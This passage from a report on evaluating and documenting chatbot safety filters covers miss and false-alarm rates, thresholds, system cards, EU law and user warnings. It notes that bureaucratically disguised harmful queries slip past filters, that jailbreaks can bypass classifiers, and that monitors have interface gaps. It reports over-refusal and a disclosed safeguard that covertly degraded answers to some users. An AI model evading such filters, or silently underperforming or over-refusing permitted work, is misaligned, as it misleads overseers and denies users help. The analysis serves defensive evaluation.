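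A filter's false alarms depend mostly on how it handles ordinary content, because nearly everything customers write is ordinary. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested general-purpose models as moderators on randomly chosen posts, of which human annotators flagged 2.4%. Several models flagged between 20% and 55%. Giving the models examples to learn from sometimes made this worse. Gemma 3 flagged 28% of the posts with one kind of example and 55% with another, so in the second case it must have flagged more than half of the harmless posts. Gemini 3.5 stayed below 6% throughout. Nearly all of the models looked excellent on posts that moderators had already acted on, so a developer who tested only with harmful posts would have missed the false alarms.

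### Other languages and borderline requests

Filters often perform best in English. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests filters against policies rooted in African cultures, every model family scored highest in English. One filter, gpt-oss-safeguard, reached an F1 of 97 in English. The researchers warn that such scores are misleading because they do not carry over to African languages with little training data.

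In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 existing filters in 13 language settings, using rules drawn from regional AI regulations. They began with plain queries that either broke or followed a rule. They then rewrote the harmful queries to sound like professional or bureaucratic enquiries, and wrote borderline but harmless queries that mentioned dangerous subjects for a legitimate purpose. The table shows four of the filters.

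| Filter | Plain harmful queries missed | Disguised harmful queries missed | Plain harmless queries blocked | Borderline harmless queries blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66% | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 56% | 96% | 6% | 0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 33% | 79% | 22% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 6% | 28% | 27% | 0% |

The filters apparently rated both harmful and harmless queries as safer when they were formally worded. A thief who writes to the shop in the formal style of an accountant may therefore be more likely to get past a filter, even without knowing any tricks for defeating one.

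Of the filters tested, only gpt-oss-safeguard can read a written policy, and the researchers gave it the relevant rule with each query. The others had to apply their built-in categories, which don't cover everything in the regulations. Qwen3Guard did far better on an older multilingual test of more conventional harms, with an F1 of 0.85 on queries. Zhao and colleagues' own filter scored highest, but they had trained it on other examples from the same benchmark. The miss rates in the table therefore show what can happen when a developer installs a filter and assumes that it enforces the developer's policy, but they don't show that Llama Guard is useless.

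### Designing a test for the shop

The shop's engineers should first write down what the filter has to stop. Their policy might forbid threats against staff, help with fraud and any reply that repeats a full card number, while explicitly allowing angry complaints and dark jokes. Without such a list, two engineers could disagree about whether the filter was wrong to block a message.

The engineers then need test cases, preferably from the shop's own traffic, because public test sets contain few messages like the shop's, such as arguments about lost parcels. A random sample of messages works well for measuring false alarms but is a slow way to find misses. If 2% of messages are harmful, as in the example at the start, the engineers would have to read about 15,000 messages to find 300 harmful ones. They can speed this up by searching complaints, using a different classifier to suggest candidates,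 and writing some cases themselves. They must not take their harmful cases from messages the filter has already blocked, because that sample can't contain any misses.

At least two people should label each case against the policy without seeing the filter's verdict. Even careful labels contain errors. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to check a sample of their labels, the average agreement was 82%. If 5% of the cases marked "harmful" are really harmless, a perfect filter will seem to miss 5%. Discarding the cases that labelers disagree about makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes many of the hardest ones, so the filter will look better than it is.

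The choice of threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let M be the cost of missing a harmful message and F the cost of blocking a harmless one. If the filter's score p is the probability that a message is harmful, letting the message through has an expected cost of pM and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The shop should therefore block when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. This works only if the scores behave like probabilities, so that about 5% of the messages with a score of 0.05 are harmful. The engineers should check this. They should also choose the threshold on one part of their data and measure the errors on another, because a threshold may happen to suit the messages it was chosen on.

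A good filter can perform poorly if its threshold is badly set. Hartmann and colleagues tested Perspective API on a set of subtly hateful texts and found that it scored the hateful text higher in 83% of random pairs of one hateful and one harmless text. But at the threshold they used, it missed 75% of the hateful texts and raised false alarms on only 1% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts. They recommend that suppliers give customers better guidance on setting thresholds. Some suppliers also withhold the scores, so developers can only compare the settings that the service offers. *Poly-Guard* (2025), for example, had to rely on fixed verdicts from services such as Azure's and Amazon's.

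The same threshold may not suit every language. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026), which studied classifiers that pass uncertain cases to a person, recommends setting a threshold and reporting results for each language separately, because combined figures hide differences between languages. The shop should do the same for any group of customers who write differently from the majority.

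### How many cases are enough

Suppose the engineers send the filter n harmful messages and it catches them all. The true miss rate could still be well above zero. If it is m, the probability of seeing no misses is (1 − m)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of m that makes this probability 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Harmful cases, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
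| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

A filter that lets through one harmful message in 18 could still catch all 50 in a test. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, engineers need 299 cases without a miss, or 473 cases if the filter misses one. When misses are more frequent, a small test can still greatly overestimate or underestimate the miss rate. Ten misses in 50 cases suggest a rate of 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 34%.

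Each language needs its own count. If 30 of the 299 cases are in German, a perfect score overall shows only that the German miss rate is probably below 9.5%. Fifty rewordings of one threat also don't count as 50 cases, because the formula holds only if the engineers drew the messages independently from the kind of traffic they care about.

Even a small test can expose a bad filter. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful messages in *Safety-Flag*, and a filter with that miss rate would have only a 1.5% chance of catching ten out of ten. A developer who seriously overestimates a filter could probably find out in an afternoon, provided that the ten messages are typical of what the filter has to stop and that the filter is tested without the main model, which might refuse messages the filter missed.

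### Testing the assembled product

A filter and the main model can make errors on the same prompts, so developers also need to test the two together. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) did this in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* with a small chatbot model of 1.5 billion parameters. They sent it 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous. They tested it with no filter, with a filter called Jev on the input, and with a tiered setup that let more prompts through but also checked some of the answers.

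| Arrangement | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts not answered |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 of 720 (73.2%) | 3 of 250 (1.2%) |
| Input filter | 17 of 720 (2.4%) | 27 of 250 (10.8%) |
| Tiered filter | 40 of 720 (5.6%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |

The first row is essential because it shows that the model left 193 of the harmful prompts unanswered without the filter. A test of the finished product alone would have attributed these to the filter. The filter reduced the number of harmful prompts answered from 527 to 17, or by 97%, but it also left 24 more harmless questions unanswered. The tiered version was slightly less protective but avoided most of the extra refusals, and it had to review the output for only 8% of the prompts.

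The shop couldn't assume these numbers would hold for its own chatbot. A larger model would refuse more by itself, so the filter would make less difference, and ordinary customers ask few questions that sound dangerous, so the refusal rate would probably be lower. But the engineers could easily copy the test design. They would run the same cases through the main model alone, the filter alone and the whole chatbot, and then look closely at the harmful messages that got past both the model and the filter.

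Developers would have to repeat the test whenever the model or the filter changed. Few companies seem to manage this well. *AlphaEval* reports a survey in which 63% of companies had little confidence that model updates improved their products. Rerunning old cases shows whether an update broke something, and engineers can add new cases as customers ask new things. They also need to test on a regular schedule, because a supplier may change a rented filter without telling them. Three of the five services that Hartmann and colleagues tested did not disclose the date of the model behind them.

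## What published documentation says about safety components

Developers who don't test a filter could still look up its miss rate if its maker publishes one, so the fourth premise depends on model cards and system cards as well as on testing. These documents have grown from a page or two to several hundred pages, and the best now describe filters at length. But the shop's engineers would struggle to learn from them how often a particular filter misses a harmful message.

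### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), so that buyers and regulators could compare models by how fairly they work as well as how accurately. A card's nine sections cover the model and its purpose, its training and test data, how its makers measured performance, the results, and any ethical concerns or warnings. The "factors" section lists the groups of people and the conditions for which performance might differ. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) describes the intended card as a page or two long, with separate results for each group.

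One of the first model cards was for a filter. Mitchell and colleagues' proposal for model cards included two examples, one for a smile detector and one for a toxicity detector, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). The toxicity detector was Perspective API's classifier, and its card gave results for two versions and for comments that mentioned different groups of people. The card measured how well the scores separated toxic comments from harmless ones across all thresholds, but a platform that removes comments needs to know the error rates at the threshold it uses. A classifier can do well on the first measure and poorly on the second. In one of Hartmann and colleagues' tests, Perspective API ranked most pairs of texts correctly but still missed three quarters of the hateful texts.

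A model card suits a smile detector, which is a single program. A chatbot also has filters, monitors and rules about who may use it, so companies began to publish system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes these as technical reports on how companies develop, evaluate and deploy AI systems. A system card lets a company document its filters, but it can be unclear whether a safety score in it belongs to the model, as it must in a model card, or to the filters, or to both together.

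### What current documents reveal about filters

Current documents differ in what they cover. OpenAI publishes a report on gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models that label text according to a policy the developer writes. Microsoft documents the filters on its Azure cloud. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a main model together with its safeguards. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), introduced one model under two names, with stronger safeguards on Fable.

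| Documents | How the filter appears | What readers learn about its errors | How strict it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard | As the product itself | Test results beside those of the models it came from | The developer's policy decides |
| Microsoft on Azure | As classifiers beside the main model | Advice to run their own tests | Blocks medium severity and above by default |
| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | As monitors with their own section | Combined performance of two monitors on difficult cases | Blocks what OpenAI's list of threats rates as high-risk |
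| Anthropic on Fable 5 | As the main difference between Fable and Mythos | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions | Deliberately cautious |

All four documents treat the filter as a separate part, so an engineer who reads them should at least know that it exists, but will find it harder to learn what errors it makes.

When Fable 5's safeguards flag a query as risky, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes affected harmless requests. False alarms therefore affected less than 5% of sessions on average too, but the figure is not a false-alarm rate, because it includes correct triggers and counts sessions rather than messages. It also doesn't measure how many risky queries the safeguards miss, since a filter that never triggered would score 0%.

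In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Most of the blocked questions were presumably harmless, so the update helped users a great deal. But a company can cut fallbacks by improving the classifier or by raising its threshold, and raising the threshold lets more harmful requests through. Readers would need the miss rate before and after the update to tell which had happened.

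OpenAI more directly tests its misuse monitors for biological, chemical and cybersecurity threats. A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation touches on one of these subjects, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether to block the response. OpenAI reports how well the two stages work together. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the earlier card for GPT-5.6 gave the monitors' end-to-end recall, which is the share of harmful items they caught, or 1 minus the miss rate.

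The choice of test cases limits how the shop could use such a miss rate. OpenAI used borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the monitors to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not yet seen in use. These cases are sensible for finding weaknesses, but the resulting miss rate probably overstates how often the monitors miss ordinary threats. It also doesn't cover card numbers or threats against the shop's staff, because these monitors don't look for them.

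Even a filter's own card can leave the miss rate unclear. Makers of filters often report F1, the single score that combines misses with false alarms. Let f be the false-alarm rate and h the share of the test items that are harmful. Then

miss rate = 1 − [F1 / (2 − F1)] × [1 + f(1 − h)/h]

Suppose a card gives a safety filter's F1 as 0.90 and its false-alarm rate as 4%. The filter missed about 5% of harmful items if a fifth of the test items were harmful, 15% if half were, and 17% if four fifths were. An engineer who doesn't know what share of the test items were harmful can't tell whether the filter missed 5% of them or three times as many.

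Microsoft says it trained and tested the Azure classifiers in eight languages, including German. It warns that quality may vary in other languages and tells customers to do their own testing whichever language they use. This is candid and useful, but the list of languages doesn't show whether the filter misses 5% or 40% of threats in German.

No published figure could show how well gpt-oss-safeguard would work for the shop, because the shop would write the policy itself. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the filter missed few openly harmful queries but over a quarter of the disguised ones. Those tests used rules drawn from AI regulations, and the shop's rules on angry complaints and dark jokes might be easier or harder to apply.

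A known gap can also affect only some developers, depending on which interface they use to connect to the model. OpenAI runs a further monitor on GPT-6 Astra, which looks for signs that the model is acting outside the user's instructions and can pause the conversation. The summary at the front of the card describes this monitoring as covering all tool use outside the company. Much later, OpenAI explains that it doesn't apply the monitor to Chat Completions, an older interface, because Astra can't reason and use tools there at the same time. On another interface, the monitor can send alerts about certain requests but can't pause them.

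### Whether a score belongs to the model or the product

The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, describes tests of OpenAI's model with several combinations of safeguards. One benchmark asked the model to help evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
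|---|---|
| With all production safeguards | 100% |
| Biology classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Biology classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| No biology safeguards in the model or around it | 0% |

Someone who saw only the first row would correctly conclude that the product was safe on this test. But in the first version, that safety depended almost entirely on the classifiers. If someone had got past them, the model itself would have refused only about one in 50 requests. SecureBio points out that attackers might bypass the classifiers with a jailbreak, and that OpenAI can disable them for trusted customers. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied the updated version, in which the model refused every request by itself. The product scored 100% both before and after the repair, so its score could not have revealed the problem.

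The 2.1% figure may make the first version look slightly worse than it was, because the model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping. SecureBio warns that the same help could still work with a harmful sequence. The result also shows the danger of judging a new model by its predecessor. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request on this benchmark with the classifiers off, but GPT-6.2 did not.

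OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra generally makes clear which parts each test covered, but the reader has to keep track.

| Test | Parts tested |
|---|---|
| Difficult prompts based on real use | The model without system-level safeguards |
| A fixed set of jailbreaks | The model without production safeguards |
| Conversations about self-harm and violence | The model alone, and with signals from other conversations |
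| Behaviour towards users under 18 | The model with protections for that age group |
| Searches for new jailbreaks | The model with its safeguards |
| SecureBio's biological requests | The model with its safeguards |

The difference between these tests' scores doesn't measure how well the filters work. On OpenAI's most severe biological requests, the model alone scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses. On SecureBio's test, the model with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse. The safeguards can't have made the model less safe, so the gap must come from the tests, which used different requests and different rules for what counted as a failure.

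SecureBio's test comes close to measuring the miss and false-alarm rates of the assembled product. GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 17.1% of the harmful requests and refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 33.8% and 1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer product missed about half as many harmful requests but raised almost five times as many false alarms. A shop that rented only the filter couldn't use these rates, because they include the model's own refusals.

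Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 presents them as two configurations of one model, which lets readers compare them directly. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1, so the scores don't reflect Fable's additional safeguards and may understate how well Fable protects its users. Anthropic kept the same division in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

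*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The blogger attributes the loss to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks. Safeguards had also lowered performance in July, when a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Some users concluded that Fable 5 had become less intelligent, although the model had not changed. They blamed the main model for the behaviour of a safety component, much as the customers in the shop example credit the safety component with the main model's skill.

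According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of the 5.1 models ran on the fallback model. The weakest part of the product was therefore a model that many users would not have known they were talking to.

Separate scores for the model and the filter don't show how often both fail on the same request. OpenAI trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers so that their errors will be less correlated. That should help, but OpenAI also uses classifiers that read the main model's internal activity, and these could fail on some of the same requests as the model. Only the tests of the model and safeguards together can show how much the separate training reduced shared failures.

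### Safeguards that change or stay hidden

A card describes a product on one date, and the filter may change before the model does. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5 in June and updated the biology safeguards in August without waiting for a new model. Any error rate measured in June would then have been out of date. The shop therefore needs the versions of both the filter and the model.

For some safeguards, documentation is the only practical way to learn that they exist. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the reaction to a passage on page 13 of the Fable 5 card. The passage disclosed that Anthropic planned to subtly reduce the quality of answers to people who seemed to be developing advanced language models. A user who received a poor answer would have seen no notice and might just have thought less of the model.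 Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to the same passage in the 319-page card.

Anthropic revised it within two days. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the earlier text described an initial version of the safeguard. The episode shows that people can learn from a system card about a component they would never see operating, but this depends on somebody reading the whole card, which the manager of an online shop is unlikely to do.

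### Audits of documentation

The first large audits looked at whether developers filled in model cards at all. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face and found that developers completed the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Engineers choosing a filter most need the sections on limitations and evaluation. But many models on the site are small experiments that nobody expects to protect a product, so these results may understate how well serious filters are documented.

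*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores major companies out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two years are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed some of the criteria and added companies, including some that disclose little. The pattern within the 2025 results matches what the individual cards suggest. Companies tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks but give less information about their methods, the involvement of outsiders, or whether test questions had appeared in the training data. Their evaluation results are also hard for others to reproduce.

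These scores are only a rough guide to how well companies document their filters, because the index gives each company a single total. A company could describe its training data well and its filters badly, or the reverse. Publishing a lot also doesn't guarantee that readers can use it. Samadi, in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, proposes a stricter test, which is whether an outsider can trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to a safeguard and the remaining risk. If a link is missing, the reader has to accept the company's judgement. For filters, the missing link is often a miss rate for the filter alone.

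### What European law requires

Two provisions of the European Union's AI Act seem to address this problem directly. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to supply instructions for use. These must include the system's purpose, its level of accuracy and the metrics used, any known circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

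Neither article applies yet. The law firm Cooley reports that the EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July 2026 and that it took effect three days later. The amendment delays the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain both articles, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Leaseurope, a trade association, lists a later date for AI built into other products.

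| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for makers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, with full enforcement powers for the EU's AI Office |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 13 and 14, for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 13 and 14, for high-risk systems built into products |

The delay does not affect the shop, because a customer-service chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. The Act reserves that category mainly for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. The shop must make sure customers know they are talking to an AI, but it does not have to tell them how often its filter fails.

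If a bank used the same filter in a system for deciding on loans, it would have a stronger claim to information. Article 25 requires the supplier of a component in a high-risk system to agree in writing to provide the information that the system's maker needs to comply with the Act, which could include error rates. But the duty does not cover most components released under free and open-source licences. Developers can download many filters, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, and a system's maker that uses a free filter may have to measure its error rates itself.

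It is also unclear how well Article 14 applies when a filter doesn't block an answer. The article addresses over-reliance on a system's output, especially information and recommendations. A loan officer who accepts a bad recommendation is a clear example. An officer who assumes an answer is harmless because no filter blocked it makes a similar mistake, but has no recommendation from the filter to question.

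Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to give downstream developers enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limits. The Act's minimum list includes the model's tasks, release date, architecture, input formats and training data, but not the miss rate of any filter sold with it. A small classifier that only labels text would probably not count as a general-purpose model.

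The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has a transparency chapter with a standard form for documenting a model. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter, which covers only the most advanced models, commit to reporting their risk assessments and safeguards to the AI Office. They need to publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The AI Office may therefore receive a fuller account of a filter than the engineers who depend on the filter.

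### Why developers report less

The best reason to withhold details about safety components is that they can help attackers. In OpenAI's searches for new jailbreaks, testers could read the company's internal safeguard policies and the model's private reasoning, and OpenAI reports that this made weaknesses easier to find. Attackers with the same access would presumably benefit too. Companies also have to protect customers' data. OpenAI can't always explain in detail why its monitor stopped a conversation, because it has promised some customers not to keep their records.

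This justifies withholding a filter's exact rules and the wording that defeats it, but it is a weaker reason to withhold an overall miss rate. A shop that knows its filter misses 20% of threats can see that it needs a second check, while a thief can't work out from that figure which threats get through. Figures for each language are a harder case, since they could point attackers to the weakest one. But attackers can also find it by trying several languages, whereas a small shop may not have the staff to do so.

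Cost is another reason. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 200,000 computing hours on powerful chips, not counting the computing used to run the attacking models. A small filter maker could not afford anything similar. Even a modest test needs people to write and label several hundred cases in each language. Once a company has done this work, though, publishing the filter's results separately from the model's costs very little.

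Companies may gain too little by publishing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found five leading companies in the middle of its ranking and suggested that they want to avoid a very low score but lack incentives to be highly transparent. Trust spillover would weaken those incentives further. In the earlier example, a customer impressed by the main model expected its filter to score 2 when only 0.6 was warranted. Publishing the 0.6 would lower that customer's opinion of the filter. The loss would be greatest for a company with an excellent main model and an ordinary filter, whose customers would also learn the most from the score.

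## Documentation practices that could correct misplaced trust

Publishing a filter's miss rate will correct misplaced trust only if people notice the figure, understand it and act differently. Researchers have tested these steps with disclaimers, accuracy figures and warnings. Most of their participants were end users, and most of the experiments concerned an AI's advice rather than a filter.

### Disclaimers and risk warnings

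The shortest form of documentation is the line "AI can make mistakes", which appears under many chat windows. An online experiment in Germany tested a more specific warning with 508 participants, who read a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them also saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was below the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. Participants' ratings were much more closely related to their general attitude to chatbots than to whether they saw the notice.

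Many participants apparently overlooked the notice, since 55% failed a question about whether they had received information on the chatbot's sources. But the notice had no significant effect on those who answered correctly either. Ignoring it did participants no harm, because the conversation was accurate and they had little at stake.

Warnings have more effect when people have to spend time on them. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 384 American adults cards about the risks of using chatbots for health information, with examples of bad answers. After a five-second delay, participants had to rate each card's importance and say whether they already knew the information on it. Another 116 people saw only the usual warning that AI can make mistakes. Afterwards, trust in chatbots for health information averaged 2.73 out of 5 among those who saw the cards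 and 3.13 among the rest.

Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about risks in general. Explaining why language models make such errors had no clear additional effect. The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions and for help living with an impairment, but not for companionship. This difference is encouraging because a filter's documentation should ideally change trust in the filter without changing trust in everything else.

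However, lower trust is not the same as better judgement. People who saw the cards were no more confident about when to use a chatbot (3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97). The cards showed only failures, so an immediate fall in trust is unsurprising. Zhou and colleagues also relied on ratings rather than people's later behaviour.

People's reports of how warnings affect them are not very informative. In a survey of 52 people, *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found that a disclaimer's position had no significant effect. Respondents rated the disclaimer's influence at between 3.23 and 3.40 out of 5, depending on its position, and at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer.

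### Figures about accuracy

A number is more informative than a general warning, but people may read it differently depending on its wording. The first experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* gave 175 students the cell-classification task described earlier. The researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure. On the one kind of image that the AI always got wrong, students made errors 13% of the time in the "20% wrong" group, 20% in the "80% correct" group, and 29% in the group given no figure.

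The difference between the first two groups could easily be chance. Only the group told "20% wrong" did significantly better than the group given no figure, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted trials with these images. The experiment therefore supports giving people an error rate, but it is weaker evidence that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct". Neither statement made students noticeably worse at the images the AI got right.

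The group with no figure also made the best estimate of the AI's overall error rate, 22% compared with a true rate of 17%, yet followed its bad advice most often. These students judged the AI's overall reliability fairly well, but not its reliability on the one kind of image that caused all its errors. Users of a filter would have the same problem if they were given only its average miss rate across all languages and most of the misses were in German.

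Knowing one error rate without the other can mislead people too. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 people look for naval mines in sonar images with an aid that marked suspicious objects. Half of them learned the aid's false-alarm rate, which was 12% in one block of images and 24% in another. The informed group trusted the aid more than the uninformed group did, and about equally at both rates.

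Equal trust in the two blocks was reasonable, so it doesn't show that any number would have reassured the participants. The aid made 17 errors per 100 images in both blocks, missing 11 of 50 mines at the lower false-alarm rate and 5 of 50 at the higher rate. The participants could not have calculated this total, because the researchers gave them a percentage for false alarms but told them only that the aid might find "more" or "fewer" mines. A shop with similar information about its filter would know how often the filter annoys customers, but not how often it lets a threat through.

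There is stronger evidence that accuracy figures can reassure people when they shouldn't. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports that people trying to detect deception trusted a program's predictions more when they saw any accuracy figure, even 50%, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. The effect of the 50% figure almost disappeared when the researchers also explained it as a frequency. But in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), an experiment on a similar task, accuracy statements and guidelines did not significantly raise trust, so this effect of accuracy figures may not be very robust.

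People sometimes seem to make little use of a stated accuracy figure. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked 94 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same face. Everyone used the same AI, which was right about 93% of the time, but its label gave its accuracy as 95% in one block, 70% in another and unknown in a third. Participants' performance did not differ significantly between the three labels. However, the AI was wrong about only 14 of the 192 pairs, which left few chances to see whether the 70% label made people more careful.

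### Warnings and checks at the moment of use

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school entrance exam and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it wrong, and answered again. One group saw a disclaimer with the advice, another saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, a third got guidance without a direct answer, and a fourth saw the ordinary advice.

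The changes reduced over-reliance, but they generally made people reject good advice as well as bad. Only the disclaimer helped people judge when to rely on the advice, and only on the logic questions. Withholding the answer made people think for themselves, but they took much longer. In some cases, people also became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

A warning that makes people more cautious in general may not help. Suppose an AI gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and someone accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong ones. That person wrongly accepts 18 and wrongly rejects 8, for a total of 26 mistakes. If a warning leads them to accept only 60% of each kind, they wrongly accept 12 and wrongly reject 32, so their total rises to 44 even though over-reliance has fallen by a third.

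Other experiments have had similarly mixed results. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises research in which making people think harder reduced over-reliance but required more effort, and in which citations raised trust even when they did little to support an answer. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that people used automated advice more accurately when the automation was more transparent, but not when they saw its confidence level.

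The engineers could use a filter's miss rate to change the threshold, add another filter or delay a launch, while the shop's customers could only use it to decide whether to paste in a card number.

### Whether developers read documentation and act on it

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes the most relevant experiments on developers. They tested a tool that uses existing model cards and records of AI incidents to draft a report that ranks a model's risks, links them to particular uses and suggests what to do about them. In one study, 50 developers each wrote two emails asking a manager to approve a model for screening job applicants. They described the risks using the new report for one email and an ordinary model card for the other, and 74% preferred the report.

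In a second study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models for a task in the media industry. With the new report, they gave better reasons for their choice and decided more cautiously. This is the best available evidence that documentation can affect which model people choose. But the researchers gave participants the documents and a task that required using them, whereas a busy engineer may never open a model card. The first study also couldn't show whether a report would stop anyone from using a model, because every email had to ask for approval.

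One developer who helped to design the report said that "few people will read through like a whole text section". Those who do may not learn much, since Rao and colleagues found only 2,672 distinct sections on risk among 461,181 model cards. Most cards had no such section, and most of the sections in the rest were copies.

*What's documented in AI?* describes an experiment in which researchers added detailed cards to models and downloads rose moderately. This suggests that some developers respond to documentation, but it doesn't show whether anyone read about a limitation and chose a different model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found almost no relation between a model's popularity and how much its card covered safety and responsibility. The two results are compatible, since a small benefit from a better card could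 be hard to detect among the other reasons for choosing a model.

No published experiment appears to have measured what developers do after learning a filter's miss rate. Researchers could give half of a group of engineers the supplier's brochure for a filter and the other half its full test record, then compare how many in each half launch it in a language where it works badly.

Testing a filter may affect developers more than reading about it. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), people identified colours with an aid whose reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. Their dependence on the aid rose and fell with its reliability, but the two groups' trust ratings did not differ. Identifying colours is far simpler than choosing a filter, but the result suggests that direct experience can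 change people's behaviour without changing how much trust they report.

### What a filter's record should contain

A better record would address particular mistakes. The table lists seven practices, the mistake that each is meant to prevent and its main cost.

| Practice | Mistake it should prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A separate record for every safety component | Judging the filter by the main model | More documents to keep up to date |
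| Capability claims kept apart from safety claims | Taking skill as a sign of safety | Less impressive marketing |
| Results with and without the filter | Crediting the filter with the main model's refusals | A second test run, with access to the unfiltered model |
| Miss rates with confidence intervals | Trusting an average or a small test | Hundreds of labelled harmful cases |
| An explicit "not tested" entry | Assuming that an unmentioned risk is covered | Lost sales and possible hints to attackers |
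| Version and expiry dates | Relying on results for an old filter | Regular retesting |
| A starter test set that developers must run on their own traffic | Assuming that the maker's results apply everywhere | Labelling time for each developer |

No experiment has directly tested any of these documentation practices as a way to correct trust in a filter, and the indirect evidence is stronger for some than for others.

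In the experiment with room assistants, giving each assistant its own voice kept one room's failures from affecting trust in the others, which gives some support for keeping separate records. But separate headings for capability and safety probably won't stop people from inferring one from the other. Myers and Everett's participants inferred good motives from intelligence even after reading a definition of intelligence that had nothing to do with motives. Separate headings would mainly help engineers who are already looking for the safety results.

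Keeping more records also creates more chances for inconsistencies. In the experiment described in *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation*, developers who kept a model card separate from their working notes spent considerable time comparing the two and deciding which to correct. A tool that kept the card and notes together removed this problem for most of its users. A team with two filters and a log classifier would similarly benefit from having its test software fill in the figures.

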